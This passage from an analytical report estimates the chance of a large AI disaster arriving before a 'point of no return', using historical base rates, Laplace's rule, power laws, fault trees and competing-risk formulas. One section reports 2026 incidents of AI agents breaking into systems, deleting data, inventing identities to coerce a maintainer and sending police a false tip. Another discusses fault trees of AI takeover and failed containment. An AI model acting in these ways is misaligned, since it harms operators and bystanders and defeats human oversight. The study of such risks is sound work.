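Another allegation involves far more deaths but no single event. +972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants and that officers approved strikes with little checking. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants.

If the count starts with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the class therefore contains at most one event with more than 50 deaths in four years. The evidence on Minab suggests that it contains none.

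### What the incidents of 2026 add

AI agents acted against their operators' wishes outside the laboratory in many cases this year, including the Hugging Face breach. Before then, one could reasonably doubt that they would. According to Harvard Gazette, agents built by Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI broke into hundreds of systems belonging to American and Australian companies and government bodies during the year. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes an Anthropic model that invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, and another that sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, which the police website filed as spam.

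Counts of such incidents vary widely by source. The AI Incident Database classified eleven of its new entries for May to July under agents and cybersecurity, though it had not yet processed several cases from late July. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the British government's AI Security Institute funds, recorded more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice its June figure, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). The Observatory collects complaints posted on X, mostly by programmers, and had passed 1,600 for the year by late summer, as Dalmacija Danas' *AI sve češće ignorira naredbe i zaobilazi zaštitu* reports. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents across OpenAI and other companies. These counts could all be accurate, because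 a news archive, a social network and companies' own records capture very different shares of the same behaviour.

Most of the incidents did no serious harm. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, Stuart Russell said in November that loss-of-control events had so far stayed in cyberspace, though he thought they could easily spread to financial markets. The clearest record of material damage is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* by Cyera, a security company with products to sell, which describes 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, Cyera's researchers reviewed 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies, and found real damage in 137 cases, 65 of them through deleted data. In one of the worst cases, an agent inside Amazon's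 cloud business took a service down for about 13 hours.

The expected number of disasters is the number of incidents times the share of incidents that become disasters. The events of 2026 greatly increased the number of incidents, but no incident has become a disaster so far. Tens of thousands of incidents without a mass casualty are less reassuring than the same number of independent trials would be. Many are repetitions of the same behaviour by a few models in test environments or software projects, where the worst outcome is a lost database. They are little help in estimating how often incidents would become disasters if the same agents ran a hospital's pharmacy or a chemical plant.

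They also don't give a failure rate. In July the AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of 122 test runs (8%), but Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. The article also describes voluntary guidance that three American agencies published on 16 October, which defines a "control incident" as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaches the limits on an agent's task or oversight. If companies begin to report control incidents, the 2027 count will rise even if the agents behave no worse.

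### Software failures and cyberattacks

Ordinary software has a longer record of disasters. The 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor reported too steep a climb, even if the reading was wrong. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Two crashes in about 500,000 flights is a rate of four per million. The AI Incident Database lists the crashes as incident 3, although MCAS followed a fixed rule and used no machine learning, so even the boundary between this class and the previous one is a matter of choice.

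The two 737 MAX crashes had the same cause, so they cannot be counted as independent events. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault and landed safely because an extra pilot in the cockpit worked out which switch to turn off. After the crash, analysts at the US Federal Aviation Administration estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet might have about 15 fatal accidents over its 45-year lifetime, or one every three years. The second crash came less than five months after the first. AI accidents can also share a cause, because millions of people use identical copies of one system and a flaw in it appears in every copy at once.

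The same holds for economic damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. Most of that was lost business, so the event might not meet a threshold that counts only property damage. In August 2003 a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room while power lines were failing. The blackout that followed affected some 50 million people and cost an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. That makes at least two accidental software failures that cost more than $1 billion in the 26 years from 2000 to 2025, or about 0.08 a year. The rate halves if we attribute the blackout to the overgrown trees that the power lines touched instead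 of the software fault.

People may now mistake software failures of this kind for AI failures. On 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration stopped all departures in the United States for over four hours, and airlines cancelled more than 7,000 flights. Three days earlier the agency had finished introducing an AI tool for managing air traffic. According to AI Edge Briefing's *The AI Edge* (2026), the transport secretary blamed overloaded routers and said the tool had no connection to the equipment that failed. The briefing noted the day after the outage that no root cause had been published. A forecaster who counted this as an AI event because of its timing would very likely be wrong.

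Engineers can usually reproduce a fault in conventional software by repeating the inputs, and then withdraw the faulty version. Help Net Security notes that AI incidents are harder to reproduce because a system's output can change with context and phrasing. An AI agent may also try another route if its first is blocked, which the CrowdStrike update could not do.

Deliberate attacks have been more costly than accidents. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya through a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread to companies worldwide, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. At least three other attacks between 2017 and 2025 probably caused over $1 billion in damage: WannaCry in 2017 and the attacks on the American payments processor Change Healthcare in 2024 and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in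 2025. Four attacks in nine years is a rate of 0.44 a year. The damage figures are rough, and many come from insurers and security companies, which have no reason to keep them low.

The Colonial Pipeline attack of May 2021 is better known than some of these but probably cost less than $1 billion. Criminals locked the company's business computers, and the company itself closed the pipeline, which carried nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. It stayed shut for about six days while drivers queued for petrol. So an attack can cause physical shortages without tampering with any machinery.

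The rate for this class depends on whether events are counted by financial losses or by deaths. Counted by losses, it is 0.44 a year. Counted by deaths, there have been no events in the 37 years since the first major internet worm in 1988, because no single cyberattack is known to have killed 50 people.

The past rate of cyberattacks is also a poor guide to AI misuse because it depends on how many people have both the skill and the motive to attack, and AI changes how many have the skill. Stephen Casper, the Belfer Center co-author, told Harvard Gazette that the strongest models are already superhuman at finding vulnerabilities, and that models anyone can download are about six months behind. Defenders have the same tools, so the rate could move either way. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify the trend in AI-assisted cyberattacks but gave up, because attackers don't disclose what they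 do and failed attacks go unreported.

### Reactors, germs and false alarms

Nuclear power has the best denominator of any class, because regulators know how many reactors exist and how long each has run. The worldwide total is about 20,000 reactor-years. Fuel has melted in three severe accidents at commercial power stations: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. That is one accident per 6,700 reactor-years, or about one every sixteen years with about 420 reactors running. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives one per 4,000 reactor-years. The US government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 added up the ways in which parts could fail and estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years for the American designs it examined. The actual worldwide rate has been three to five times higher than that estimate.

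The accident rate also fell over time, which the average doesn't show. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened within roughly the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one accident per 2,000 reactor-years. There has been one accident in the 16,000 or so reactor-years since then, while a forecaster in 1987 who extended the early rate would have expected about eight. It is doubtful whether AI will follow the same course, because reactor operators learned from accidents on machines whose physics stayed the same, while AI developers replace their models every few months with more capable ones.

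If a harm event requires more than 50 deaths, the nuclear class shrinks to one or two events. About 30 people died from the Chernobyl explosion and from radiation sickness within months, so it qualifies only if later cancer deaths count. The World Health Organization thought these might reach 4,000 among the people most exposed. The Japanese government attributes at most one death to Fukushima's radiation, but the evacuation and its hardships caused more than 2,000. The number of deaths caused by AI in a large accident could be just as debatable.

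The number of deadly laboratory escapes is uncertain. The clear case is Sverdlovsk in 1979, where anthrax from a Soviet military plant killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat until 1992. The influenza strain that spread around the world in 1977 killed perhaps 700,000 people. It was almost identical to strains from around 1950, so it very probably came from a laboratory stock or a vaccine trial. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. Depending on which of these count, there were between one and three escapes with more than 50 deaths in the 76 years from 1950 to 2025, or 0.01 to 0.04 a year. Nobody knows how many laboratories handled dangerous germs in those years, so we can't calculate a rate per laboratory.

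Pandemics of any origin are more frequent. Counting influenza in 1918, 1957, 1968, 1977 and 2009 and COVID-19 gives six in 108 years, or about 0.06 a year. This rate measures how often public health services fail to contain a pathogen, and is very weak evidence of how often somebody will make one with help from AI. Biological terrorism is a closer reference class, and no such attack is known to have killed 50 people. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, failed with anthrax in 1993 and turned to nerve gas, which killed about a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Casper says that there has been no major AI-assisted biological or chemical incident either. The record suggests that lack of skill was the main obstacle. AI may supply that skill, so these counts may not stay at zero.

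Nuclear command is the class with many near misses and no disaster. In November 1979 American officers saw signs of a massive Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise into the live warning system. In September 1983 Soviet satellites signaled five incoming missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. *Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 report from the London think tank Chatham House, lists thirteen cases of near use between 1962 and 2002, or 0.32 a year. In the 77 years since the Soviet Union's first nuclear test, nobody has launched a nuclear weapon by mistake.

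We can't turn that record into a probability of disaster without knowing how close each case came, which historians dispute. Reports also arrive late. The world learned only in 2002 that a Soviet submarine officer had argued against firing a nuclear torpedo during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, so any list of near misses will undercount recent years. AI companies can also withhold their own near misses for weeks or longer. Most importantly, a person had time to doubt the machine in both the 1979 and the 1983 case, but an AI agent that acts at machine speed with its operator's passwords may leave nobody time to do so.

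### How long the first disaster takes

Another approach is to measure how long new technologies of any kind take to produce their first major disaster. Wide adoption has no exact date, so the simplest measure is the time from the first commercial use to the first accident with more than 50 deaths. Cinema took sixteen months. The Lumière brothers sold their first tickets in December 1895, and in May 1897 a projector lamp started a fire at a Paris charity bazaar that killed over 120 people. Jet airliners took six years, from 1952 to the crash of a Soviet Tu-104 in 1958. Passenger railways took 12 years, from the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line in 1830 to the derailment and fire near Versailles in 1842. Nuclear power took 32 years, from a small Soviet station in 1954 to Chernobyl, which passes 50 deaths only if later cancers are counted.

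Four disasters in a combined 51 years of waiting is a rate of about 0.08 a year. At that rate, it is unsurprising that generative AI has gone four years without a clear case.

But this class is chosen with hindsight, because railways and reactors come to mind for their disasters. Countertop microwave ovens have been on sale since 1967, hand-held mobile phones since 1983 and MRI scanners since the early 1980s, and none of them has killed 50 people in a single malfunction. Adding their roughly 147 years without a disaster to the exposure lowers the rate to 4 in 198, or 0.02 a year, and adding more harmless technologies would lower it further. A fair sample would need a list drawn up for another purpose, before looking at the accidents, that included every technology that has not yet had a disaster. Even then, the definition of a disaster would matter. If it includes misuse, mobile phones no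 longer count as harmless, because the bombers who killed more than 190 people on Madrid's trains in 2004 used phone alarms as triggers.

Forecasters can also choose different starting dates. Dating nuclear power from 1970, when dozens of reactors were running, shortens the wait from 32 years to 16. Calendar years may be the wrong unit for AI, which has spread much faster than railways did. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of Americans using conversational AI each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. If the risk depends on use, there was far more exposure in the last year than in the three before it.

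### Malfunction, misuse and loss of control

| Class of event | Count | Exposure | Rate | Bears most on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, over 50 deaths in one event | 0 or 1 | 4 years | 0 or 0.25 a year | Depends on the case |
| 737 MAX, fatal crashes | 2, one cause | 500,000 flights | 4 per million flights | Malfunction |
| Software failure, over $1 billion | At least 2 | 26 years | 0.08 a year | Malfunction |
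| Nuclear power, fuel melts | 3 | 20,000 reactor-years | 1 per 6,700 reactor-years, or 0.06 a year worldwide | Malfunction |
| Laboratory escape, over 50 deaths | 1 to 3 | 76 years | 0.01 to 0.04 a year | Malfunction |
| New technology, first accident over 50 deaths | 4 | 51 or 198 years | 0.08 or 0.02 a year | Malfunction |
| Cyberattack, over $1 billion | At least 4 | 9 years | 0.44 a year | Misuse |
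| Cyberattack, over 50 deaths | 0 | 37 years | None observed | Misuse |
| Biological terrorism, over 50 deaths | 0 | 76 years | None observed | Misuse |
| Pandemic of any origin | 6 | 108 years | 0.06 a year | Misuse, for scale only |
| Nuclear command, near misses | 13 | 41 years | 0.32 a year | Loss of control, by analogy |

Annual rates for malfunction range from about 0.01 to 0.08, a narrower range than one might expect across such different technologies. Software failures deserve the most weight because AI is software and, like other software, tends to fail in many places at once. These rates are for whole industries with decades of engineering practice. AI has less, so a rate near the top of the range seems a sensible starting point.

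For misuse, the forecast depends more on the harm threshold than on anything in the historical record. Costly cyberattacks are already frequent, so AI would only need to contribute to one for it to count. If attacks costing more than $1 billion continue at 0.44 a year and AI contributes materially to half of them, there will be an average of 0.22 such AI harm events a year, and the chance of at least one within five years is about 67%. The same record offers almost no evidence about attacks that kill at least 50 people, so a forecast for that threshold has to rest on how much AI adds to an attacker's skill, which cannot be estimated from past attacks.

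No past disaster is a close precedent for losing control of an AI. No reactor, virus or aircraft has tried to evade the people in charge of it, so the count is zero because there were no opportunities for such a disaster. The nuclear false alarms are similar only in that a system nearly escaped human judgement. The AI agents of 2026 have produced many near misses, but over only about a year. A forecaster who applies the nuclear or software rate to this danger assumes that a system pursuing its own goal fails about as often, and as badly, as one that merely breaks.

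## Turning a short record into a probability

Dividing past events by exposure gives no useful rate when there have been no events. No proven AI disaster has killed more than 50 people in the four years since ChatGPT's release, so the estimated rate is zero, but that doesn't mean such a disaster is impossible.

### When nothing has happened yet

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this situation in the eighteenth century, using the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose that every year has the same unknown probability p of a disaster. Before looking at the record, Laplace gives equal weight to every value of p between 0 and 1. Statisticians call such a starting distribution a prior. The probability of n clean years in a row is (1 − p)^n, so after n clean years the weight on each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)^n, and high values lose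 most of theirs. Averaging the chance of m more clean years over these new weights gives

∫(1 − p)^(n+m) dp / ∫(1 − p)^n dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The chance of at least one disaster in the next m years is what remains:

m/(n + m + 1).

For the next year alone, m is 1 and the chance is 1/(n + 2), which is the rule of succession. It gives the same answer as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a disaster and one without, and then calculating the fraction of years with a disaster.

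With four years since ChatGPT and no disaster, the chance of one is 1/6 for the next year and 5/10, or 50%, for the next five. But the count could equally start in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Seventy years without a disaster give 1/72 for the next year and 5/76, or 6.6%, for the next five. Both calculations apply the same rule to the same world, but the earlier start date lowers the five-year probability by a factor of more than seven.

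Both figures also assume a record with no disasters. If a judge decided that AI contributed materially to the missile strike on the school in Minab, the short record would contain one disaster in four years, and the same method would give a probability of 78% for the next five years. The long record contains no disasters only if the rule-based software of the 737 MAX does not count as AI.

The unit of time matters too, though much less. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade. The other counts ten yearly trials and gives 52%. They disagree because their priors differ. Before any observations, the yearly version of the rule implies a 91% chance of an earthquake within the first decade,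 and the ten-year version implies 50%.

Sevilla and Erdil address this by using ever shorter units of time. The chance of t more years without a disaster after T years without one then approaches 1/(1 + t/T), regardless of the starting unit. This puts the chance of the AI disaster within five years at 56% with the short record and 6.7% with the long one. Changing the start date therefore moves the answer by almost fifty percentage points, compared with at most six for changing the unit. Sevilla and Erdil advise against using their formula when the record is much shorter than the forecast period, or when there is good reason to expect a long wait. A five-year forecast from a four-year record is close to the first limit.

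Other priors look just as neutral as Laplace's and give different answers. The Jeffreys prior puts extra weight on values of p near 0 and 1, on the grounds that many things almost never happen or almost always do. In effect, it adds half a disaster and half a clean year to the record, so the chance of a disaster in the next year is 1/(2n + 2) instead of 1/(n + 2). After four clean years, the chance is 10% for the next year and 32% for the next five.

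One can also avoid priors altogether and ask how high p could be before the clean record becomes surprising. Setting the probability of n clean years to 5% gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this 95% upper bound for small medical trials in which no patient has had the side effect being studied. After 70 years without an event, the bound is 4.2% a year, close to the 3/n shortcut. After four years without one, it is 53% a year, which rules out very little.

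People mistakenly use upper bounds as forecasts. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, point out that researchers have wrongly taken three to be a reasonable maximum for the number of events in the next n trials, when it limits only the average number. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that the bound can mislead even people who choose it out of caution. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The 3/n bound put the false-positive rate at 0.023%, which implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. With the three statisticians' best estimate of the false-positive rate, 1 in 14,000, the chance was 5.3%, so the bound had understated her risk.

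The same can happen with warning shots. Somebody may use the upper bound for the probability of a harm event in order to be careful about AI. This makes waiting look safer, because a high probability of a survivable disaster also makes a timely warning look more likely. It is better to use one's best estimate and decide separately how cautious to be.

### Bringing in what we already know

Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of a disaster in the first year, before there is any record. Hardly anyone in November 2022 would have put the chance of AI killing more than 50 people at once within a year near that high. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (Davidson, 2021) makes this objection about a different event, the arrival of AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Applied from 1956, Laplace's rule implied a 91% chance that researchers would succeed within ten years.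 Because the prior starts far too high, its estimate is still too high after decades of failure.

Davidson's remedy is to choose the first-year probability from reference classes. If it is 1/N, and we keep one imaginary disaster in the record but add more imaginary clean years, the chance of at least one disaster in the next m years becomes

m/(N + n + m − 1).

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Annual malfunction rates for reactors, software and new technologies ranged from about 0.01 to 0.08, so a first-year probability of 2%, or N = 50, is a reasonable example.

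| Method | Next five years, after 4 clean years | Next five years, after 70 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 50% | 6.6% |
| Jeffreys prior | 32% | 3.4% |
| 95% upper bound, held for five years | 98% | 19% |
| First-year probability of 2% | 8.6% | 4.0% |

With the informed prior, the start date changes the answer by a factor of about two instead of seven. At the top of the malfunction range, with a first-year probability of 8%, the two figures are 24% and 5.8%. Davidson found a similar pattern for human-level AI by 2036. Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raised the probability from 12% to 19% when the first-year probability was 1/50, but left it at 1.5% when the first-year probability was 1/1000. So the start date mostly determines the estimate for a forecaster who claims no prior knowledge. A forecaster who uses other technologies as a guide has to defend that comparison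 instead, which is at least an empirical question.

Winkler and colleagues recommend the same approach in medicine. After 167 patients had received a new X-ray contrast agent without a serious reaction, the 3/n bound was 1.8%. The old agent caused such a reaction in 0.15% of patients, and using a prior based on that figure, the estimated risk to the next patient was about 0.02%. Nearly all the useful information came from the old agent, because the new agent's record was too short to be very informative on its own.

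The forecaster still has to choose a start date. Davidson looks for a date before which the absence of the event tells us very little about its chance afterwards. By that standard 1956 is a poor choice for AI disasters, because the programs of the 1960s controlled almost nothing that could kill 50 people. The release of ChatGPT is a better choice, but counting the years since then treats 2023 as just as good a test as 2026.

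### When exposure grows every year

Davidson faced an extreme version of this problem, because people have arguably tried to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting every year equally would add almost 7,000 years of failure to the record, even though very little technological progress happened in most of them. Weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress reduces them to the equivalent of between 139 and 220 modern years.

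For AI disasters, the obvious way to weight each year is by how much people use AI. Suppose use doubles every year, and call the past year's use one unit. The past four years then contain 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 1.875 units, and the next five will contain 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62. Replacing time with use in Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives a disaster probability of 62/63.875, or 97%, compared with 56% when every year counts the same.

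Starting the count in 1956 adds only about an eighth of a unit and leaves the answer at 97%. The start date no longer matters, but only because the forecast covers 33 times as much exposure as the record, which makes the record nearly worthless. The formula's inventors advise against using it in this situation. The 97% mostly reflects the prior, so it would be wrong to read it as a finding about AI.

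A more informative method is to state a hazard rate for the coming year and then let it grow. If H is the sum of the yearly hazards, the chance of at least one harm event is 1 − e^(−H). Suppose the hazard in the coming year is 0.02. If it stays constant, H is 0.1 after five years and the chance is 9.5%. If it doubles every year, H is 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.62 and the chance is 46%. However, 44% of that 46% falls in the fifth year and only 4% in the first. If the point of no return comes in year four, most of the increase from growth comes too late to serve as a warning.

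The hazard may grow more slowly than use, because each use may become safer. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the risk for chatbots fell from 60% to 33%. If each year the risk per use fell by the same proportion and use doubled, the hazard would grow by only 10% a year, and the five-year chance would be about 11%.

Growing AI capability should raise the estimate. A year in which no AI escaped its developer's control is weak evidence of safety if no AI that year was able to. The LessWrong post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that the rule assumes independent trials, whereas better technology presumably makes success more likely over time. Davidson's central estimate of the probability of human-level AI by 2036 was 4% when counting calendar years, 8% when counting growth in researchers' work, and 15% when counting growth in computing power. Progress since 2021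 has made all three figures look too low. Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how close researchers were to human-level AI, and a forecast of AI disasters based only on the absence of past disasters leaves out the same kind of evidence.

### From small accidents to large ones

Small AI accidents are common even though large ones are missing, and a forecaster can use the sizes of the small ones to estimate how often large ones will occur. The usual tool is a power law. If r events a year exceed some size x₀, the yearly rate above a larger size x is

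r × (x/x₀)^(−a),

where a is the tail index. A smaller index means a heavier tail, with more of the very large events.

Suppose AI causes 20 events a year that each cost more than $10 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's damage threshold of $100 billion is 10,000 times higher, or four tenfold increases. With a tail index of 1, each tenfold increase in size makes events ten times rarer, so the rate above the threshold is 20/10,000, or 0.002 a year. With an index of 0.6, each tenfold increase makes events only about four times rarer, so the rate is 20 × 10,000^(−0.6), or about 0.08 a year. The chance of at least one such event over five years is 1% with an index of 1 and 33% with an index of 0.6.

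Telling these indices apart takes a lot of data. The standard error of an estimated index is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of events. With 20 events and an estimate of 0.8, the 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 1.15, which includes both values in the example. Even with 100 events, the interval runs from 0.64 to 0.96, and the implied rate above $100 billion varies by a factor of almost twenty across that range.

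Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this approach on a much better record, which covered 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. They removed the attack on New York of 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people. The next largest had killed about 500. They then used the remaining data to estimate how likely at least one attack the size of the New York attack had been. To do this, they drew 10,000 random resamples of the attacks, fitted a curve to the large attacks in each, and averaged the resulting probabilities.

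If attacks that killed at least ten people follow a power law, each of the 13,274 attacks had a 0.0027% chance of reaching the size of 11 September. The expected number of attacks that large over the forty years is then 0.36, which gives a chance of about 30% of at least one. The paper's exponent of 2.4 describes the density, which is one power steeper than the rate of attacks above a given size, so the tail index is about 1.4. Using 2.4 as the tail index would make an attack that large look about 275 times too rare.

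| Curve fitted to the large attacks | Chance of at least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, from ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point chosen from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

Clauset and Woodard could not rule out any of these shapes from the data, so they report best estimates ranging from 11% to 35%, with intervals around them running from 6% to 67%. These estimates support their conclusion that an attack of that size was not a statistical outlier. But they are much less precise than a planner would want, even though they draw on thousands of events. AI has only a few years of patchy incident reports.

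They also forecast the decade from 2012 to 2021, and the result depended heavily on exposure. The chance of another attack of that size was 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with 2,000, and 64–94% with 10,000. A power law converts a forecast of small events into a forecast of large ones, so growing exposure is still a problem.

The method assumes that attacks are independent and that their sizes follow one unchanging distribution. *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013), which introduces the paper, notes that other statisticians questioned both assumptions. The choice of class matters here too, since Clauset and Woodard's estimate rose to 56% when they modelled each type of weapon separately. A single distribution is harder to assume for AI. An agent that deletes a company's database and an agent that shuts down a power grid may share a cause, but nobody can be confident of learning much about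 attempts to escape human control by counting deleted databases. The extrapolation is most plausible for malfunctions that differ mainly in how many customers they affect.

### Building the probability from causes

A forecaster who doesn't trust counts of past events can instead estimate the probability from causes, using a fault tree. Engineers put the accident at the top of the tree, its immediate causes below it, and the causes of each of those below them. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. If the causes are independent, the probability that all of them occur is the product of their probabilities, and the probability that at least one occurs is one minus the probability that none does.

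Suppose a country's hospitals use an AI system to set drug doses. For a disaster to happen, the system must make a serious and widespread error (probability 0.1 a year), pharmacists must then approve the doses (0.2), and the hospitals must miss the pattern until more than 50 patients have died (0.05). Multiplying these invented numbers gives a probability of 0.001 a year, and the calculation doesn't require data on past disasters.

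Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree for a far larger event, in which an AI takes control from humanity and causes a global catastrophe. The tree starts with a "seed AI", a system that can improve itself repeatedly until it far surpasses people. Six conditions must hold for the catastrophe to happen. Such self-improvement must be possible, somebody must build the seed AI, and containment must fail. People must also fail to give the AI safe goals, the AI must not make its goals safe itself, and nothing may deter it from acting on its unsafe goals.

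Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, because they considered most of the inputs too uncertain. Small disagreements about the inputs compound quickly in their model. The catastrophe has a probability of 26% if each condition has a probability of 80% given the others, but only 1.6% if each has a probability of 50%.

The incomplete paths through the tree are the ones relevant to a warning shot. Suppose that every condition for catastrophe holds except the failure of containment, so people catch a self-improving AI with harmful goals before it can take over. This is close to the failed takeover that Kokotajlo had in mind in 2020. If each condition has a probability of 0.8, this near miss has a probability of 0.8^5 × 0.2, or 6.6%, and the catastrophe is four times as likely. If containment failed only 20% of the time, the near miss would be four times as likely as the catastrophe. Better containment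 therefore makes a warning more likely and the catastrophe less likely, provided that people notice what they have contained.

Even the type of gate can be uncertain. The tree includes four safety measures that developers might build into a seed AI, and Barrett and Baum mark the gate joining them "AND/OR?" because nobody knows whether one measure would be enough or all four are needed. If each fails independently half the time, the overall chance of failure is 6% when one working measure is enough and 94% when all four must work. Data on the individual measures can't show which type of gate is correct.

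Fault trees also give the wrong total when branches are missing. The total is too low if the tree omits a cause under an OR gate, and too high if it omits a necessary condition under an AND gate. Barrett and Baum sensibly add catch-all branches for other kinds of seed AI and other failures, but a forecaster then has to guess the probability of something nobody has described. People also tend to give too little weight to whatever a tree omits. Even with detailed engineering data, the *Reactor Safety Study* estimated a core-melt rate well below the rate later observed worldwide.

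Some accidents are hard to represent on a tree. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps step-by-step pathways for six kinds of risk, also without probabilities, and draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that in complex and tightly coupled systems, minor failures can interact in unforeseen ways and end in catastrophe, even when each part appears to work as intended. An analyst who considers how each part might fail on its own can easily miss such an accident. AI agents that trade, negotiate or share computer systems seem likely to cause some accidents of this kind.

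Common causes are probably the more serious problem for AI. In the hospital example, the product of 0.001 depended on pharmacists and hospitals catching errors independently of the AI. Suppose the hospitals replace the pharmacists with a second AI built on the same model. It may well miss an error for the same reason the first AI made it, say with a probability of 0.8. If the software that looks for unusual deaths also uses that model, its chance of missing the pattern might be 0.5. The probability of disaster is then 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.04 a year, which is forty times higher even though the tree has the same shape. Barrett and Baum's conditions can share causes too, since a developer in a hurry is likely to neglect both containment and safe goals. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each is conditional on the failures already assumed, and to estimate these conditional probabilities,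 the forecaster has to know what the safeguards have in common.

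## Which comes first, the disaster or the point of no return

A forecaster who gives a harm event a 46% chance within five years still has to consider whether the point of no return will come first. Statisticians call this a competing-risks problem. It also arises in estimating how often artificial hips wear out, because some patients die before their hip fails. In the warning-shot forecast, the point of no return corresponds to the patient's death, and a harm event that happens after it doesn't count as a warning shot.

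### The race between two hazards

Let a be the hazard rate of a warning shot and b the hazard rate of the point of no return, and suppose that both are constant and independent. A warning shot requires both a disaster and a change of course, so a is the hazard rate of harm events multiplied by the chance that such an event changes policy. If harm events occur at a rate of 0.08 a year, the top of the range for malfunctions, and each has a 50% chance of changing policy, then a = 0.04 a year. Let L be the response lag, the time between a warning shot and the policy it prompts taking effect. A warning shot at time t comes in time if the point of no return comes after t + L.

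The chance that the first warning shot falls in a short interval dt around t is a e^(−at) dt, and the chance that the point of no return comes later than t + L is e^(−b(t+L)). Multiplying the two and adding up over all t from zero to infinity gives

P(in time) = ∫ a e^(−at) × e^(−b(t+L)) dt = a/(a + b) × e^(−bL).

The fraction a/(a + b) is the chance that the warning shot happens before the point of no return. The second term is the chance that the point of no return then does not arrive for at least another L years. The formula combines all three factors from the start of the report. It also allows for several disasters, since a disaster that changes nothing does not end the race between the warning shot and the point of no return.

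This illustration assumes a = 0.04 and a lag of one year. A constant hazard equals ln 2 divided by the median waiting time in years, so if the median time to the point of no return is four years, b is about 0.17. The chance of a warning shot in time is then 0.19 × 0.84, or about 16%. If the median is 20 years, b is about 0.035 and the chance is 0.53 × 0.97, or about 51%. In the four-year case, the point of no return comes first 81% of the time, and in the remaining 3% of cases the warning shot comes less than a year before it.

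The 51% is less comforting than it looks because the formula sets no time limit on the warning shot. With a = 0.04, about a third of the 51% comes from warning shots after 2040. The chance of a warning shot in the next five years is about 16% with the 20-year median and 10% with the four-year median.

### When both hazards grow with capability

Those two examples hold a at 0.04 while b changes fivefold, which is a strong assumption. More capable AI probably causes more accidents and also brings the point of no return closer. Suppose both hazards are proportional to some measure of capability c(t), so that a(t) = αc(t) and b(t) = βc(t). Then c(t) cancels out of a/(a + b), and the probability that the warning shot comes first is α/(α + β) however fast AI progresses. Faster progress makes both events happen sooner, but it reduces the chance of a timely warning only through the response lag,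 because parliaments would take just as long to act.

Multiplying both rates in the 20-year case by five gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.175, and the median time to the point of no return falls to four years. The chance of a warning shot in time is about 45%, compared with 16% when only b rises. If the hazards keep growing, the lag does more damage, because the danger is greater at the end of the lag than at the start. With growth at rate g, and G = e^(gL) for the growth over one lag, the same integral gives

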